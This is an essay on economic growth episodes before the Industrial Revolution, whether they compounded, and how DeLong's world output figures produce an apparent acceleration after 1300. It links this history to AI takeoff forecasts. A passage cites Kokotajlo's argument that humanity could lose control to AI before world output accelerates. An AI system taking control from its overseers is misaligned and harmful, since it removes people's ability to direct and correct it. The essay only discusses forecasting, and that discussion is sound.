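# Episodes of faster economic growth before the Industrial Revolution, and whether they compounded

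## What would it mean for an episode of growth to compound?

Before 1800, economic output grew slowly almost everywhere, but several economies grew unusually fast for decades or centuries, among them classical Greece, Rome, Song China, medieval Europe and the Dutch Republic. Most of these later stagnated or shrank, whereas Britain's growth after about 1800 continued and spread to other countries. Economic historians still argue over how large the early episodes were, why they ended and whether they left later generations any richer. People who forecast that artificial intelligence will sharply raise growth also draw on this history, but they disagree about what it implies.

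### Total output, income per head and doubling times

Total output is everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for prices. For the world as a whole, economists call it gross world product (GWP). Income per head, or GDP per capita, is total output divided by population. The two can move in opposite directions. In *Dating the Great Divergence* (2020), the economic historian Stephen Broadberry describes how the Black Death killed around a third of Europe's people within three years, which cut total output but left many survivors with more land and capital each, and so a higher income. In ordinary times, total output grows at roughly the growth rate of population plus that of income per head.

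Growth compounds because each year's percentage increase applies to the whole total, including what earlier years added. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage rate gives the approximate number of years a quantity takes to double. At 2% a year it doubles in 35 years, at 0.3% in about 233, and at 0.05% in 1,400. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, compares growth of 8% per century between 800 and 1600 with 2% per year today. The earlier rate is a little under 0.08% a year, which doubles a quantity in about 900 years.

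### Four outcomes

An economy whose output starts at 100 and grows at 0.05% a year reaches about 111 after 200 years. If a growth episode raises the rate to 0.3% a year for those 200 years, output reaches 182, about 65% more than it would have been at the slower rate. Nobody alive at the time would find this dramatic, since 0.3% a year adds only about 9% in thirty years. Whether the episode mattered in the long run depends on what happens in the following 200 years.

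In a reversal, output falls back to the old path. In a level gain, growth returns to its old rate but output stays higher than it would have been. In sustained growth, the economy keeps growing at 0.3%. In accelerating growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. The table assumes the simplest rule, that doubling output doubles the growth rate.

| What follows the episode | Annual growth, years 200 to 400 | Output in year 200 | Output in year 400 |
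|---|---|---|---|
| (No episode at all) | 0.05% | 111 | 122 |
| Reversal | about −0.2% | 182 | 122 |
| Level gain | 0.05% | 182 | 201 |
| Sustained growth | 0.3% | 182 | 331 |
| Accelerating growth | rising from 0.3% to about 0.75% | 182 | about 450 |

After a level gain, the economy stays 65% ahead of its old path, whereas sustained growth widens the lead every year. Under the rule for accelerating growth, output would become infinite about 333 years after the episode, which is why mathematicians call such growth hyperbolic. A real economy might follow this rule for a while, but it could not follow it to that point.

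These outcomes take a long time to tell apart. Fifty years after the episode, the economy is at 211 under sustained growth and 214 under accelerating growth, and nobody can estimate medieval output to within 2%. The difference matters to forecasters of AI-driven growth. Some of them see accelerating growth in the long history of world output, and treat a takeoff, meaning a transition to far faster growth driven by advanced AI, as a continuation of that pattern. That view is harder to defend if the typical fast episode ended in a reversal or a level gain.

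An episode can also leave a lasting level gain in total output (more people, more farms, more cloth) but a complete reversal in income per head. The usual explanation comes from Thomas Malthus. In a Malthusian economy, higher income makes the population grow faster. The larger population then has less land and other resources per person, which pushes income per head back down.

### Goldstone's efflorescences

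Jack Goldstone, a world historian, thought that his colleagues had divided the past into Malthusian stagnation and modern growth, and that a good deal of history fitted neither. In an article for the Journal of World History (2002), he argued that many premodern and non-Western economies had gone through spurts of real growth, which he called efflorescences. Population and living standards must both rise, and towns and technology should advance with them. Josiah Ober, a historian of ancient Greece, quotes the definition in a briefing for the Hoover Institution: a "relatively sharp, often unexpected upturn in significant demographic and economic indices", usually with political expansion, new institutions and a cultural flowering. The requirement that population rise excludes the gains after the Black Death, when living standards rose because the population had fallen.

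Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, describes the mechanism. A cluster of improvements in farming, energy, transport or government raises productivity faster than population can grow. More output and new products expand trade, which raises incomes further. Once the whole economy has adopted the improvements, the gains stop, while population growth continues or resumes and absorbs what remains of them. In medieval Europe, one of his three main cases in 2002, the improvements were horse collars, three-field rotation with heavy ploughs, and wind and water mills.

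Golden Age Holland has the best figures, because Jan Luiten van Zanden and Bas van Leeuwen have built historical national accounts for it, which estimate past GDP from records of harvests, wages, prices, trade and occupations. On their numbers, as Goldstone reports them, income per head rose by about 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s while population rose by 37%, so total output more than doubled in fifty years. Total output kept growing strongly until the 1640s, but population grew at least as fast and income per head stood still. In the first years of the nineteenth century, income per head was only 4.4% above its level of the 1590s. The Dutch episode therefore ended in the 1590s if measured by income per head, or in the 1640s if measured by total output. On either measure, it left a higher level but not continuing growth.

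Qing China is more doubtful. *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* (Goldstone 2015) describes a lower Yangzi that prospered on cotton. In the dry north, thread turned brittle during spinning, so farmers sold raw cotton to the humid Yangzi delta and bought back cloth, on terms that favoured the delta. In the eighteenth century northern households discovered that they could spin in damp cellars, and the delta's advantage began to disappear just as its population was growing fast. Broadberry's estimates for China as a whole show efflorescences under the Northern Song and the Ming, but under the Qing they show income per head falling steeply as population grew. On those figures Qing China fails Goldstone's own test. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since the delta could have boomed while the rest of China grew poorer. Broadberry does plot a separate line for the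 delta, but he derives it by applying the delta's lead over the rest of China in the 1820s to all earlier years, so it cannot show a local boom.

Goldstone wrote in 2002 that none of these golden ages, or efflorescences, had sustained a sharp rise in income per head beyond two or three generations of population growth. Ober accepts the concept of an efflorescence but rejects this limit on its length. Ober (2022), in *Economic Development in Antiquity*, estimates that Greek consumption per head roughly doubled between 800 and 300 BC, growing about 0.15% a year, while the population of the Greek world rose at least tenfold. He calls his figures very rough.

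Broadberry makes a more basic objection to Goldstone's claim that an efflorescence usually had a "ratchet effect", in which the society kept its new techniques and capital and, barring war, plague or the loss of major markets, could stay at the higher income for several generations. Broadberry thinks this conflates growth followed by shrinking with growth followed by a plateau. Gains in the level of income can also compound, though slowly, if each new episode starts from the plateau of the last. If five episodes in one country each raised income per head by half and every gain held, income per head would end up about 7.6 times as high as it began. Broadberry argues that if ratchets had been the norm, income per head would have trended upward for most of world history, but the national accounts mostly show no such trend before 1800. He makes exceptions for Britain and Holland from the mid-fourteenth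 century and, to some extent, for Japan.

Wage data support him on the general pattern. Ober estimates that labourers in Athens around 350 to 300 BC earned 3.7 to 4.6 times bare subsistence. The figure for Amsterdam in 1650 to 1699 is 4.33, and Amsterdam is the best-paid of the ten places in a table of labourers' earnings that Goldstone reproduces. The comparison is loose, because the Athenian ratio is based on the price of wheat and the Dutch one on a fuller basket of goods. But the later peak is no higher than the earlier one, despite the two thousand years and several golden ages between them.

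### The case for a flat past

Other economic historians find no significant growth over the same millennia. Gregory Clark, in *Why Is the Global Divide Between Rich and Poor So Vast?*, an extract from his 2007 book *A Farewell to Alms*, writes that income per person before 1800 varied across societies and epochs but had no upward trend. In a draft chapter, *The Logic of the Malthusian*, he argues that the average person in the farming economies of 1800 lived, if anything, worse than our remote ancestors. He rejects Angus Maddison's estimates that GDP per head in western Europe rose from $450 in AD 1 to $1,232 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Even that rise is less than 0.06% a year.

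DeLong writes in *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"* that there was essentially no growth before 1500, if growth means a significant and sustained improvement in the living standards of a typical human. In *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus*, he puts the living standard of ordinary people, excluding the elite, at about $2.50 a day from 3000 BC to 1500.

DeLong estimates that technology improved by about 5% per century before 1500 and that population growth of about 10% per century was enough to cancel the benefit. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, he multiplies average income by the square root of population to capture the progress that income per head misses. If income stays the same, a 10% larger population raises this index by about 5%, which matches his figure for technology. In *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, he puts the index at 0.08 in 3000 BC, 0.3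 around AD 150, 1 in 1870 and 27 today. He too calls the peak around 150, the time of the Roman, Parthian and Han empires, an "efflorescence".

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of what to measure. Goldstone examines whether population and income rose together in particular regions over decades. Clark and DeLong compare living standards across thousands of years to see whether the typical person ended up better off. Clark's claim is consistent with any number of efflorescences, as long as each one reversed, and with gains in the level of total output, as long as population grew enough to offset them.

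The method behind the flat estimates could hardly detect a local episode. DeLong (2014), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]*, has no direct data on early incomes and infers them from population. He reasons that a well-fed preindustrial population grows by about 2.5% a year, and since world population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, most people must have lived close to subsistence. That is a sensible inference about a six-thousand-year average, but it has little bearing on Athens in the fourth century BC or Holland in the sixteenth, because a region that doubled its income for a century would barely move the average.

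The inputs are weak as well. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a critique by a historian of the ancient world at Book and Sword, points out that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and that compilers of world population figures often assumed smooth exponential growth and chose their numbers to fit. DeLong also argues from skeletons, putting the average height of preindustrial men at about 63 inches (160 cm). The critique responds that studies of bones from premodern Europe and the Mediterranean give 165 to 170 cm. People in the past were still poorer than people today, but the greater heights weaken the case that they were uniformly close to hunger.

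Some of the disagreement remains. If Britain and Holland kept the income they gained after the Black Death, as Broadberry maintains, then living standards there trended upward well before 1800, and Clark is wrong about two of Europe's best-documented economies. The two camps also disagree about how well ordinary people lived in antiquity. DeLong finds it very hard to believe that a typical inhabitant of the Roman Empire lived on more than $2.50 a day, and DeLong (2026) disputes the economist Rafael Guthmann's claim that western living standards rose and fell in three great "supercycles" over four thousand years. The Athenian wages are evidence against DeLong's view because they were paid to labourers, not the rich, but they cover only one city and exclude everyone who worked without a wage, including many of the enslaved.

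## Did world output speed up around 1300?

An average growth rate over thousands of years can hide sudden changes, so some AI forecasters have searched the history of gross world product for periods when growth sped up abruptly. The years after 1300 look like one. In DeLong's 1998 estimates, world output shrank by about a fifth between 1100 and 1300, then grew to 2.4 times its 1300 level by 1600. If these estimates are right, world economic growth could speed up sharply long before steam power.

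### A test for abrupt growth

The interest in 1300 comes from a definition of how abrupt an AI takeoff would be, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff is far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. Christiano's definition has the advantage that anyone can check it against past output figures.

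AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, turned Christiano's definition into a general rule: before output doubles in n years, it has already doubled at least once in 4n years or less. The project searched for exceptions in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), with Daniel Kokotajlo as corresponding author. If history contained no exceptions, a takeoff faster than Christiano's slow one would be unprecedented.

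The search found two apparent exceptions, both prehistoric. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without any earlier doubling in as few as 24,000 years. Figures for this period are sparse, but AI Impacts estimated that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years at the pace of the preceding 15,000. The change roughly coincides with the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, because in DeLong's preferred figures output doubled between 1800 and 1850 but had already doubled in the 150 years before 1800.

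According to a note on the page, the spreadsheet behind the search is temporarily wrong, but DeLong's tables do contain both exceptions. The tables may be wrong about prehistory, though. They show world population doubling from 7 to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BC, which accounts for nearly all the growth in output. DeLong mentions one authority, Blaxter, whose estimate for around 5000 BC is some eight times everyone else's, or about 40 million people. That is more than the tables give for 1600 BC, so if Blaxter is right, the sudden doubling disappears.

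Christiano once described his factor of four as roughly what it would take to exceed any plausible historical precedent. He withdrew that description after someone pointed out the AI Impacts findings. He suspected that future revisions of the data would make those early accelerations look less sharp, but he did not think a jump beyond the factor of four would look very strange even then. At the time, he put the chance of such a jump with AI at about 30%.

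AI Impacts left the years after 1300 off its list. It noted that world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled over the 1,200 years up to 1300. But output had doubled over the 1,200 years up to 1200, before the thirteenth-century decline, so the period was "not technically an instance" but a case of briefly accelerating growth.

Growth after 1300 did not come close to breaking the rule. The rule counts any earlier doubling, and in DeLong's preferred figures output rose from $6.35 billion in 1000 BC to $13.72 billion in 500 BC. After a doubling in 500 years, only a doubling in less than 125 years could break the rule. Output took about 230 years to double from 1300, if it grew smoothly between the dates in the table. Starting from 1300 also makes growth look faster, because 1300 is the low point of a slump. Measured from 1100, output had still not quite doubled by 1600.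 AI Impacts also noticed the slump and suggested that growth after a decline might be a different kind of case from the ones it was looking for.

### What the 1998 figures contain

The acceleration may be real even though it fails the test. A 2.4-fold rise in output over three centuries, after two centuries of decline, would be a striking change, but whether to believe it depends on how DeLong made his figures. AI Impacts took its data from a Wikipedia article that drew most of its numbers from DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998). DeLong multiplied the economist Michael Kremer's estimates of world population by his own estimates of income per head. He published several versions, two of which appear below. All amounts are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

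| Year | Population (millions) | Income per head, preferred series ($) | Total output, preferred series ($ billion) | Total output if income per head was constant before 1500 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 320 | 124 | 39.60 | 36.67 |
| 1200 | 360 | 104 | 37.44 | 41.25 |
| 1300 | 360 | 89 | 32.09 | 41.25 |
| 1340 | 370 | 109 | 40.50 | 42.39 |
| 1400 | 350 | 128 | 44.92 | 40.10 |
| 1500 | 425 | 138 | 58.67 | 48.70 |
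| 1600 | 545 | 141 | 77.01 | 76.41 |

Nobody could live on $89 a year at 1990 prices, but DeLong's incomes are this low because he wanted to allow for goods that people in the past could not buy at any price. He reckoned that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" credited the period since 1800 with an extra fourfold rise in income. He also published a series without this adjustment, which he called "ex-Nordhaus" after the economist William Nordhaus. In that series, income per head in 1300 is $331. Before 1800 the adjustment divides every income by about 3.7, so both series have the same medieval growth rates, and the unadjusted one is not an independent check on the jump.

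In the preferred series, output rose by 40% between 1300 and 1400. Population fell slightly over that century, from 360 to 350 million, so the entire rise comes from a 44% increase in income per head, but DeLong had no records of world income in the fourteenth century. Over the whole period from 1300 to 1600, both contributed, with population growing by about half and income per head by a little more than half.

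### Income inferred from population

DeLong inferred early income per head from population growth. He compared Angus Maddison's estimates of world income per head, which begin in 1820, with the growth rate of world population. The two rose together from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War. Each additional percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per head, and the fit was close, with an adjusted R² of 0.84 (a perfect fit would be 1). DeLong then applied this relation to earlier centuries, inferring that people were relatively well off when Kremer's population estimates grew quickly and close to subsistence when they stagnated.

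DeLong acknowledges that accepting his estimates requires a reader to be "enough of a Malthusian" to believe that income above subsistence drove population growth, and that the correlation after 1820 was no coincidence. When Equitable Growth reprinted the paper in 2014, he wrote that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air" by reasoning from slow population growth. He also said it was time to update the estimates because his thinking had changed on a number of issues.

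The relation is a poor guide to the fourteenth century for two reasons. In Kremer's figures, world population growth ranged from roughly 0.4% to 1.1% a year between 1800 and 1940, and from about −0.1% to 0.25% between 1300 and 1600, so DeLong was extending a line well beyond the data he had fitted it to. Industry, trade and medicine were also changing together in the nineteenth century, which could have raised both income and population growth without higher income causing faster population growth.

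The plague is a harder problem because DeLong's relation treats any fall in population as a sign of poverty. In a Malthusian economy, population can fall because people have become too poor to raise children, but it can also fall because disease has killed many of them, which leaves the survivors richer, as the Black Death did in Europe. Applied directly to the years from 1340 to 1400, the relation would put income per head at about $232 in the unadjusted series, roughly 30% below the lowest figure he gives for any date over a million years.

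In his table, income instead rises over those years, from $109 to $128 in the preferred series, while population falls from 370 to 350 million. He must therefore have smoothed the growth rates in some way that he does not explain in the paper.

A simple rule reproduces his unadjusted incomes for every date from AD 1 to 1650, to within about a dollar. It starts from $340 at zero population growth and adds $1,165 for each percentage point of average growth. The average covers three intervals, the one just before the date and the two after it:

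income per head = 340 + 1,165 × average population growth (% a year)

| Date | Growth in the interval before | Growth in the next interval | Growth in the interval after that | Average | Income by the rule ($) | Income in DeLong's unadjusted series ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 0.00% | 0.07% | −0.09% | −0.01% | 331 | 331 |
| 1340 | 0.07% | −0.09% | 0.19% | 0.06% | 406 | 406 |
| 1400 | −0.09% | 0.19% | 0.25% | 0.12% | 476 | 476 |

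The match is too close to be luck, although the rule is a reconstruction and DeLong may have reached the same numbers another way. Under the rule, the income figure for 1300 oddly reflects plague deaths that came almost half a century later. This helps make it the lowest in the table, lower even than the figure for one million BC.

The averages for 1300 and 1340 share two of their three intervals. The average for 1340 leaves out 1250 to 1300, when population did not grow, and includes 1400 to 1500, when it grew by 0.19% a year. The entire rise in income per head between 1300 and 1340 therefore comes from population growth after 1400. The further rise between 1340 and 1400 also comes from later population growth, in the sixteenth century. The smoothing makes this later growth look like a burst of prosperity just before the Black Death.

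The slump before 1300, like the fast recovery after it, comes from DeLong's method of estimating income. Output in the preferred series falls by 19% between 1100 and 1300, although population rises from 320 to 360 million. In Kremer's estimates, population stops growing in 1200. The relation converts this into falling income, which outweighs the increase in population.

### The series without the jump

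In his other series, DeLong assumes that income per head stayed at $115 until 1500. Output then rises by less than 3% between 1300 and 1340 and falls below its 1300 level by 1400. By 1600 it is 1.85 times its 1300 level.

Even 1.85 is probably too high. DeLong says Maddison preferred to assume that, after 1500, income per head grew by 0.2% a year in western Europe, 0.1% in eastern Europe and Latin America, and not at all in Asia and Africa. But in the table, average income for the whole world grows by 0.2% a year, the rate the text gives only for western Europe. If income per head had stayed at $115, output would have grown only as much as population, by 51% in three hundred years. World population did not reach twice its 1300 level until 1750.

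In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, a review of the long-run datasets, Newberry rejects this constant-income series because it "assumes a particular answer to most of the question without argument". He prefers DeLong's unadjusted series, which at least allows income to vary. The objection is fair, since assuming constant income cannot prove that there was no acceleration. The comparison is still useful because both series use the same population figures, so the jump after 1300 must come from DeLong's assumption about income. That assumption treats fifteenth-century population growth as a sign of fourteenth-century prosperity.

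DeLong's later position is closer to the series he chose not to use. He estimates a constant $2.50 a day for ordinary people before 1500. That figure excludes the elite, but it is hard to reconcile with a 44% rise in average income during the fourteenth century.

### How good are the population figures?

The medieval figures in these series depend entirely on Kremer's population estimates, since DeLong had no other evidence about the period. He remarks that most authorities agree closely on world population, but that this does not make the estimates correct. Newberry explains that they agree because most compilers start from earlier compilations and adjust them a little, so recent tables can still contain guesses from 40 to 100 years ago. Kremer took most of his figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who themselves relied on work from the 1940s. McEvedy and Jones joked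 that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the sky", and they based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today.

HYDE, a database of historical population and land use built largely on McEvedy and Jones, gives cautious error ranges of 25% for 1700, 50% for 850 and 75% for AD 1, and a second set twice as wide. A much smaller error is enough to change the result for 1300. If the true population in 1400 was 10% higher, at 385 million instead of 350 million, the reconstructed rule gives a rise in income of about 10% between 1300 and 1340 instead of 23%.

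The Maddison Project, a research group at the University of Groningen that continues Maddison's work, publishes income estimates by region from AD 1. When Newberry added the regions together, he also found a medieval jump, with a sharp rise around 1250 followed by a slow decline until about 1700. He judged this an artefact, probably because the regions do not cover the whole world and the gaps between them change over time. In any case, neither jump is evidence for the other, because they come at different dates and incomes move in opposite directions after them. He thinks the record of income per head has only one important transition, the Industrial Revolution.

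### Recovery from disaster?

Forecasters have argued about the same data point. In December 2020 Kokotajlo published a post, alternatively titled *Why AI Takeover Might Happen Before GDP Accelerates*, in which he called world output an overrated measure for forecasting AI. He thought humanity might lose control of its future to AI before growth rose noticeably. As a historical parallel, he pointed out that by 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, while gross world product still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity.

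A commenter disputed the parallel, arguing that growth in Europe had already become extraordinary by 1700. The commenter was probably Christiano, since Kokotajlo later mentioned that Christiano had objected to his historical precedent. On Maddison's figures, the population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% a year between 1700 and 1820. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. If world population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000 times, but it is usually estimated to have multiplied about fifty times.

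Kokotajlo answered with growth rates he had calculated from Wikipedia's copy of DeLong's figures. The rate for 1300 to 1350, 0.47% a year, was by far the highest before 1650 and exceeded even the 0.40% for 1650 to 1700. He discounted it as an artefact of recovery from various disasters. Wikipedia's table misdates DeLong's 1340 value to 1350, and with the correct date the rate is about 0.58%.

The commenter disagreed, arguing that if a period includes both the disasters and the recovery, the disasters should if anything lower its average growth, yet growth from 1000 to 1500 was still unusually fast, especially in Britain. Kokotajlo largely agreed. He had thought growth before 1700 was little faster than at various earlier times, and he now accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had believed. He also acknowledged that his data might be bad.

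Averaging across the disasters is a sensible way to separate recovery from new growth, and the reply holds for Britain, but it is much weaker for the world as a whole. In Kremer's estimates, world population grew by 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500, hardly more than the 0.08% a year over the previous two thousand years. Output in DeLong's preferred series grew by about 0.10% a year between 1000 and 1500, slightly less than the 0.11% a year over the previous five centuries.

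Kokotajlo was right to discount the growth rate for the early fourteenth century, but recovery from earlier losses is not a good reason to do so. Kremer's estimates of world population do not fall before 1300, so there were no population losses to make up. The Black Death did not reach Europe until 1347, after the years in question, and the slump in output before 1300 is inferred from stagnant population. The rate is high because of how DeLong estimated income, regardless of any disasters in the thirteenth century.

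### Growth after 1400

Without the imputed incomes, the acceleration starts about a century later and is much gentler. In Kremer's estimates, world population grew by 0.19% a year in the fifteenth century, slightly slower than between 500 and 400 BC, and by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth, the fastest rate in his table up to that time. Recovery from the plague accounts for only the beginning of this growth, because at the fifteenth century's average rate population would have passed its 1340 level by about 1430. By 1600 it was 47% above that level. An increase this large is probably real despite the poor data, but the estimates are too rough to date its start confidently to a particular century.

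It was also less of a break with the past than it appears from the two fast centuries alone. From 1300 to 1600, including the plague, population grew by an average of about 0.14% a year, the same as between 1000 and 500 BC. In Kremer's table it did not grow at all between 1600 and 1650, and the sustained rise came afterwards. World totals built from population cannot show whether income per head rose in the 1300s. Wages, prices and harvests in particular countries are better evidence.

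## What happened in Greece, Rome, the Abbasid caliphate and China?

Few wages and prices survive from before 1300, and many of those come from a few places, such as Athens, Egypt and Baghdad. For the rest of the ancient world, historians use proxies, which are physical remains that should become more common as an economy grows, such as house foundations, sunken ships and traces of smelting in polar ice. China has better records, because its officials counted households and farmland for tax purposes over many centuries. Converting those counts into estimates of output still requires large assumptions.

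### Greece, about 800 to 300 BC

Population and living standards in Greece fell steeply after the Bronze Age palace states collapsed around 1200 BC. In a 2004 article, *Economic Growth in Ancient Greece*, the Stanford archaeologist Ian Morris estimated that consumption per head later rose by 50% to 100% between 800 and 300 BC, or 0.07% to 0.14% a year. Ober's proposed doubling is at the top of that range.

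Houses are the most direct evidence of living standards. In a table that Ober prepared for the Hoover Institution, Greek houses of the fourth century BC have 3.5 times the floor plan of ninth-century ones, and household goods increased five- to tenfold. Average consumption rose much less than either, because poor families spend most of their income on food, and the amount people eat can't grow that much. The excavated houses may also exaggerate the change. Stone foundations outlast mud and timber, and archaeologists dig in towns more often than on farms. If well-off townspeople left a larger share of the fourth-century remains than of the ninth-century ones, the typical house grew less than the excavated ones did.

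Other rows of the table measure the size of the whole economy or only how much people wrote down and buried. The number of personal names known from Attica, the region around Athens, rose fourteenfold between the sixth and fourth centuries, but Athenians had also begun carving many more inscriptions. The median size of coin hoards doubled and the average quadrupled, so the largest hoards must have grown the most.

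Population is harder to estimate than house size. The historian Mogens Herman Hansen estimated from the areas inside town walls that mainland Greece had 3 to 3.5 million people in the fourth century BC. The 1889 census counted about 2.2 million in nearly the same territory, and by then Greece was beginning to need foreign grain. Hansen inferred that about a million ancient Greeks had lived on imports. The blogger Pseudoerasmus (2015), in *Economic Growth in Ancient Greece*, objects that Greek farmers in the 1880s could buy cheap wheat from America and Ukraine, which gave them a reason to grow vines and olives instead. The number of people the land fed in 1889 is therefore a poor guide to the number it could feed.

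A follow-up post, *Ian Morris’s calculations about the ancient Greek economy* (Pseudoerasmus, 2015), makes the bolder claim that Morris's own figures imply an unbelievable rate of growth, but it confuses output per square kilometre with output per head. Morris thought that population density rose from 3 or 4 people per square kilometre around 800 BC to between 12 and 15 by 500 BC. Pseudoerasmus multiplies this three- to fivefold increase by the 1.5- to twofold rise in consumption and concludes that output per head grew by 0.3% to 0.46% a year, which would match or beat eighteenth-century England. Those rates are for output per square kilometre. Output per head rose only 1.5 to 2 times, as the ancient historian Sean Manning tried to explain in the comments. A smaller correction is valid, because Morris assumed that Greeks consumed 90% of their income in 800 BC and 75% in 300 BC. Income must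 therefore have risen faster than consumption, at about 0.12% to 0.18% a year.

Pseudoerasmus thinks the Greeks fed their larger population mostly by reoccupying land their ancestors had abandoned and then settling more land abroad, in Sicily, southern Italy and around the Black Sea. Population and income can rise together in a Malthusian economy as long as it keeps adding land. Morris's population densities partly support this account. One commenter tabulated them as 10 people per square kilometre in 1200 BC, 4 in 730 BC and 15 in 500 BC, in which case more than half of the later increase only made up for the earlier loss. Ober, however, believes Greece had already recovered by about 800 BC, so all growth after that was new.

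Ober's tenfold increase in population also covers a much larger area at the end than at the start. By 300 BC only about a third of Greeks lived in "core Greece", roughly the territory of the Greek state in 1890. Many of the others lived in colonies on land that had previously fed other peoples, so the total population of the Mediterranean grew by less than the Greek population did.

The peak came between about 350 and 300 BC. Ober estimates that core Greece then had about 3 million people, consuming on average three times bare subsistence. In the Greek world as a whole, 32% of people lived in towns of 5,000 or more, a share that England and Wales reached only around 1800. Archaeologists have found signs of decline in core Greece from the third century BC, while the Greek cities of western Anatolia prospered until the second. After AD 400 the core seldom had more than a million inhabitants,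 who consumed about 1.5 times subsistence. The gains in population and consumption had disappeared, and the population did not return to its ancient peak until the early twentieth century.

### Rome, about 200 BC to AD 150

Ober estimates that Greece grew about twice as fast as the Roman Empire at its height, which implies that Roman income per head grew by 0.07% or 0.08% a year. At that pace, income per head would rise by about 30% between 200 BC and AD 150. Total output is even less certain, because estimates of how many people Augustus ruled differ by a factor of three.

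The best-known evidence comes from shipwrecks. The archaeologist A. J. Parker catalogued more than a thousand of them in *Ancient Shipwrecks of the Mediterranean and the Roman Provinces* (1992), and the largest numbers date from the first centuries BC and AD. If a fixed share of voyages ends in shipwreck, more wrecks mean more trade. But divers usually notice an ancient wreck because of its mound of amphorae, the clay jars in which merchants shipped wine and oil. Under the Empire merchants began to use wooden barrels, which rot, so trade may have held up after the number of known wrecks declined. Divers have also explored the coasts of France and Italy far more thoroughly than those of North Africa. Many wrecks have only a rough date, and the peak can move between these two centuries depending on how a researcher spreads the wrecks over their possible years.

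Greenland's ice gives a more precise chronology. Roman silver came largely from lead ores, and smelting them released lead into the air. Some of it fell on Greenland with the snow, which built up in yearly layers. *Lead Pollution Recorded in Greenland Ice Indicates European Emissions Tracked Plagues, Wars, and Imperial Expansion during Antiquity* (McConnell et al., 2018) uses several measurements for each year from 1100 BC to AD 800 and a model of the winds to estimate European emissions. Emissions rose with Carthaginian and Roman mining, chiefly in Spain, and fluctuated with the wars of the Republic. They peaked under the Empire, fell sharply during the plagues of the second and third centuries, and stayed low for more than 500 years.

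McConnell and colleagues concluded that the economy grew throughout the first two centuries of the Roman Empire, until the Antonine plague of the 160s. Lead emissions alone cannot establish that, because they show only that silver production stayed high, which could have happened even if incomes had stopped rising. Emissions would also fall if a vein in Spain ran out, even if there were no slump elsewhere.

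The skeletal evidence on Roman living standards is less favourable. Adults in the former western provinces were taller after the Empire fell, even though towns, trade and manufacturing had shrunk. Book and Sword criticises economists who find this puzzling because they expect people who own more durable goods to be physically better off too. Height depends on food and disease in childhood. Roman towns exposed children to infection, and after the population fell the survivors had more pasture. Short skeletons are therefore compatible with rising incomes, but they make a large improvement in ordinary diets unlikely.

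Wages do not show great prosperity either. Walter Scheidel's *Real Wages in Early Economies* (2010) found that unskilled workers in most ancient societies, including Roman Egypt, earned the equivalent of about 3.5 to 6.5 litres of wheat a day. Ober gives 13 to 16 litres for Athens. Robert Allen's *How Prosperous Were the Romans?* (2009) used the maximum wages and prices that the emperor Diocletian decreed in AD 301, and placed Roman labourers roughly level with those of eighteenth-century southern Europe and Asia, and well below those of London or Amsterdam. However, Egypt was only one province, and Diocletian issued his decree more than a century after the boom had ended.

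In *In Search of Roman Economic Growth* (2009), Scheidel argued that Rome had a one-off gain from conquest. Plunder, slaves and safer sea routes raised incomes in the last two centuries BC, but growth faded as population caught up. In *The Roman Market Economy* (2013), the economist Peter Temin instead described connected markets that went on raising incomes under the emperors. His main statistical evidence is that wheat was cheaper farther from Rome, the largest buyer, as one would expect if distant provinces were selling into a single market. He had only about half a dozen prices to test this with.

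Scheidel and Temin disagree more about dates than about the long run. As Pseudoerasmus describes Temin's argument, the gains from joining markets can last a while but eventually diminish, because further trade adds little once each region is growing or making what it does best. Both theories therefore predict a one-time rise in income. Scheidel thinks this rise was complete by about the time of Augustus, while Temin thinks it continued into the second century. The ice record supports the later date for silver mining, but there is no comparable record of ordinary incomes.

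### The Abbasid lands, about 750 to 1000

The Abbasid dynasty took over the Islamic caliphate in 750 and in 762 founded Baghdad, which soon became one of the largest cities in the world. The main quantitative study is by Şevket Pamuk and Maya Shatzmiller (2014), *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500*. They compared the money wages of unskilled workers in Egypt and Iraq with the cost of basic goods and found that wages stayed above bare subsistence for most of the Middle Ages. They attribute the high early wages to a shortage of labour after the Justinianic plague, which first struck in 541 and kept returning until about 750.

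Like the gains after the Black Death, these wages are not in themselves an efflorescence. But Pamuk and Shatzmiller also argue that well-paid workers could afford more than the cheapest food, and that their spending encouraged the manufacturing and trade of the Islamic Golden Age. Wages that stayed high while the population recovered would be evidence of such growth. The surviving wage records are too few and scattered, especially for Iraq, to give a reliable annual growth rate.

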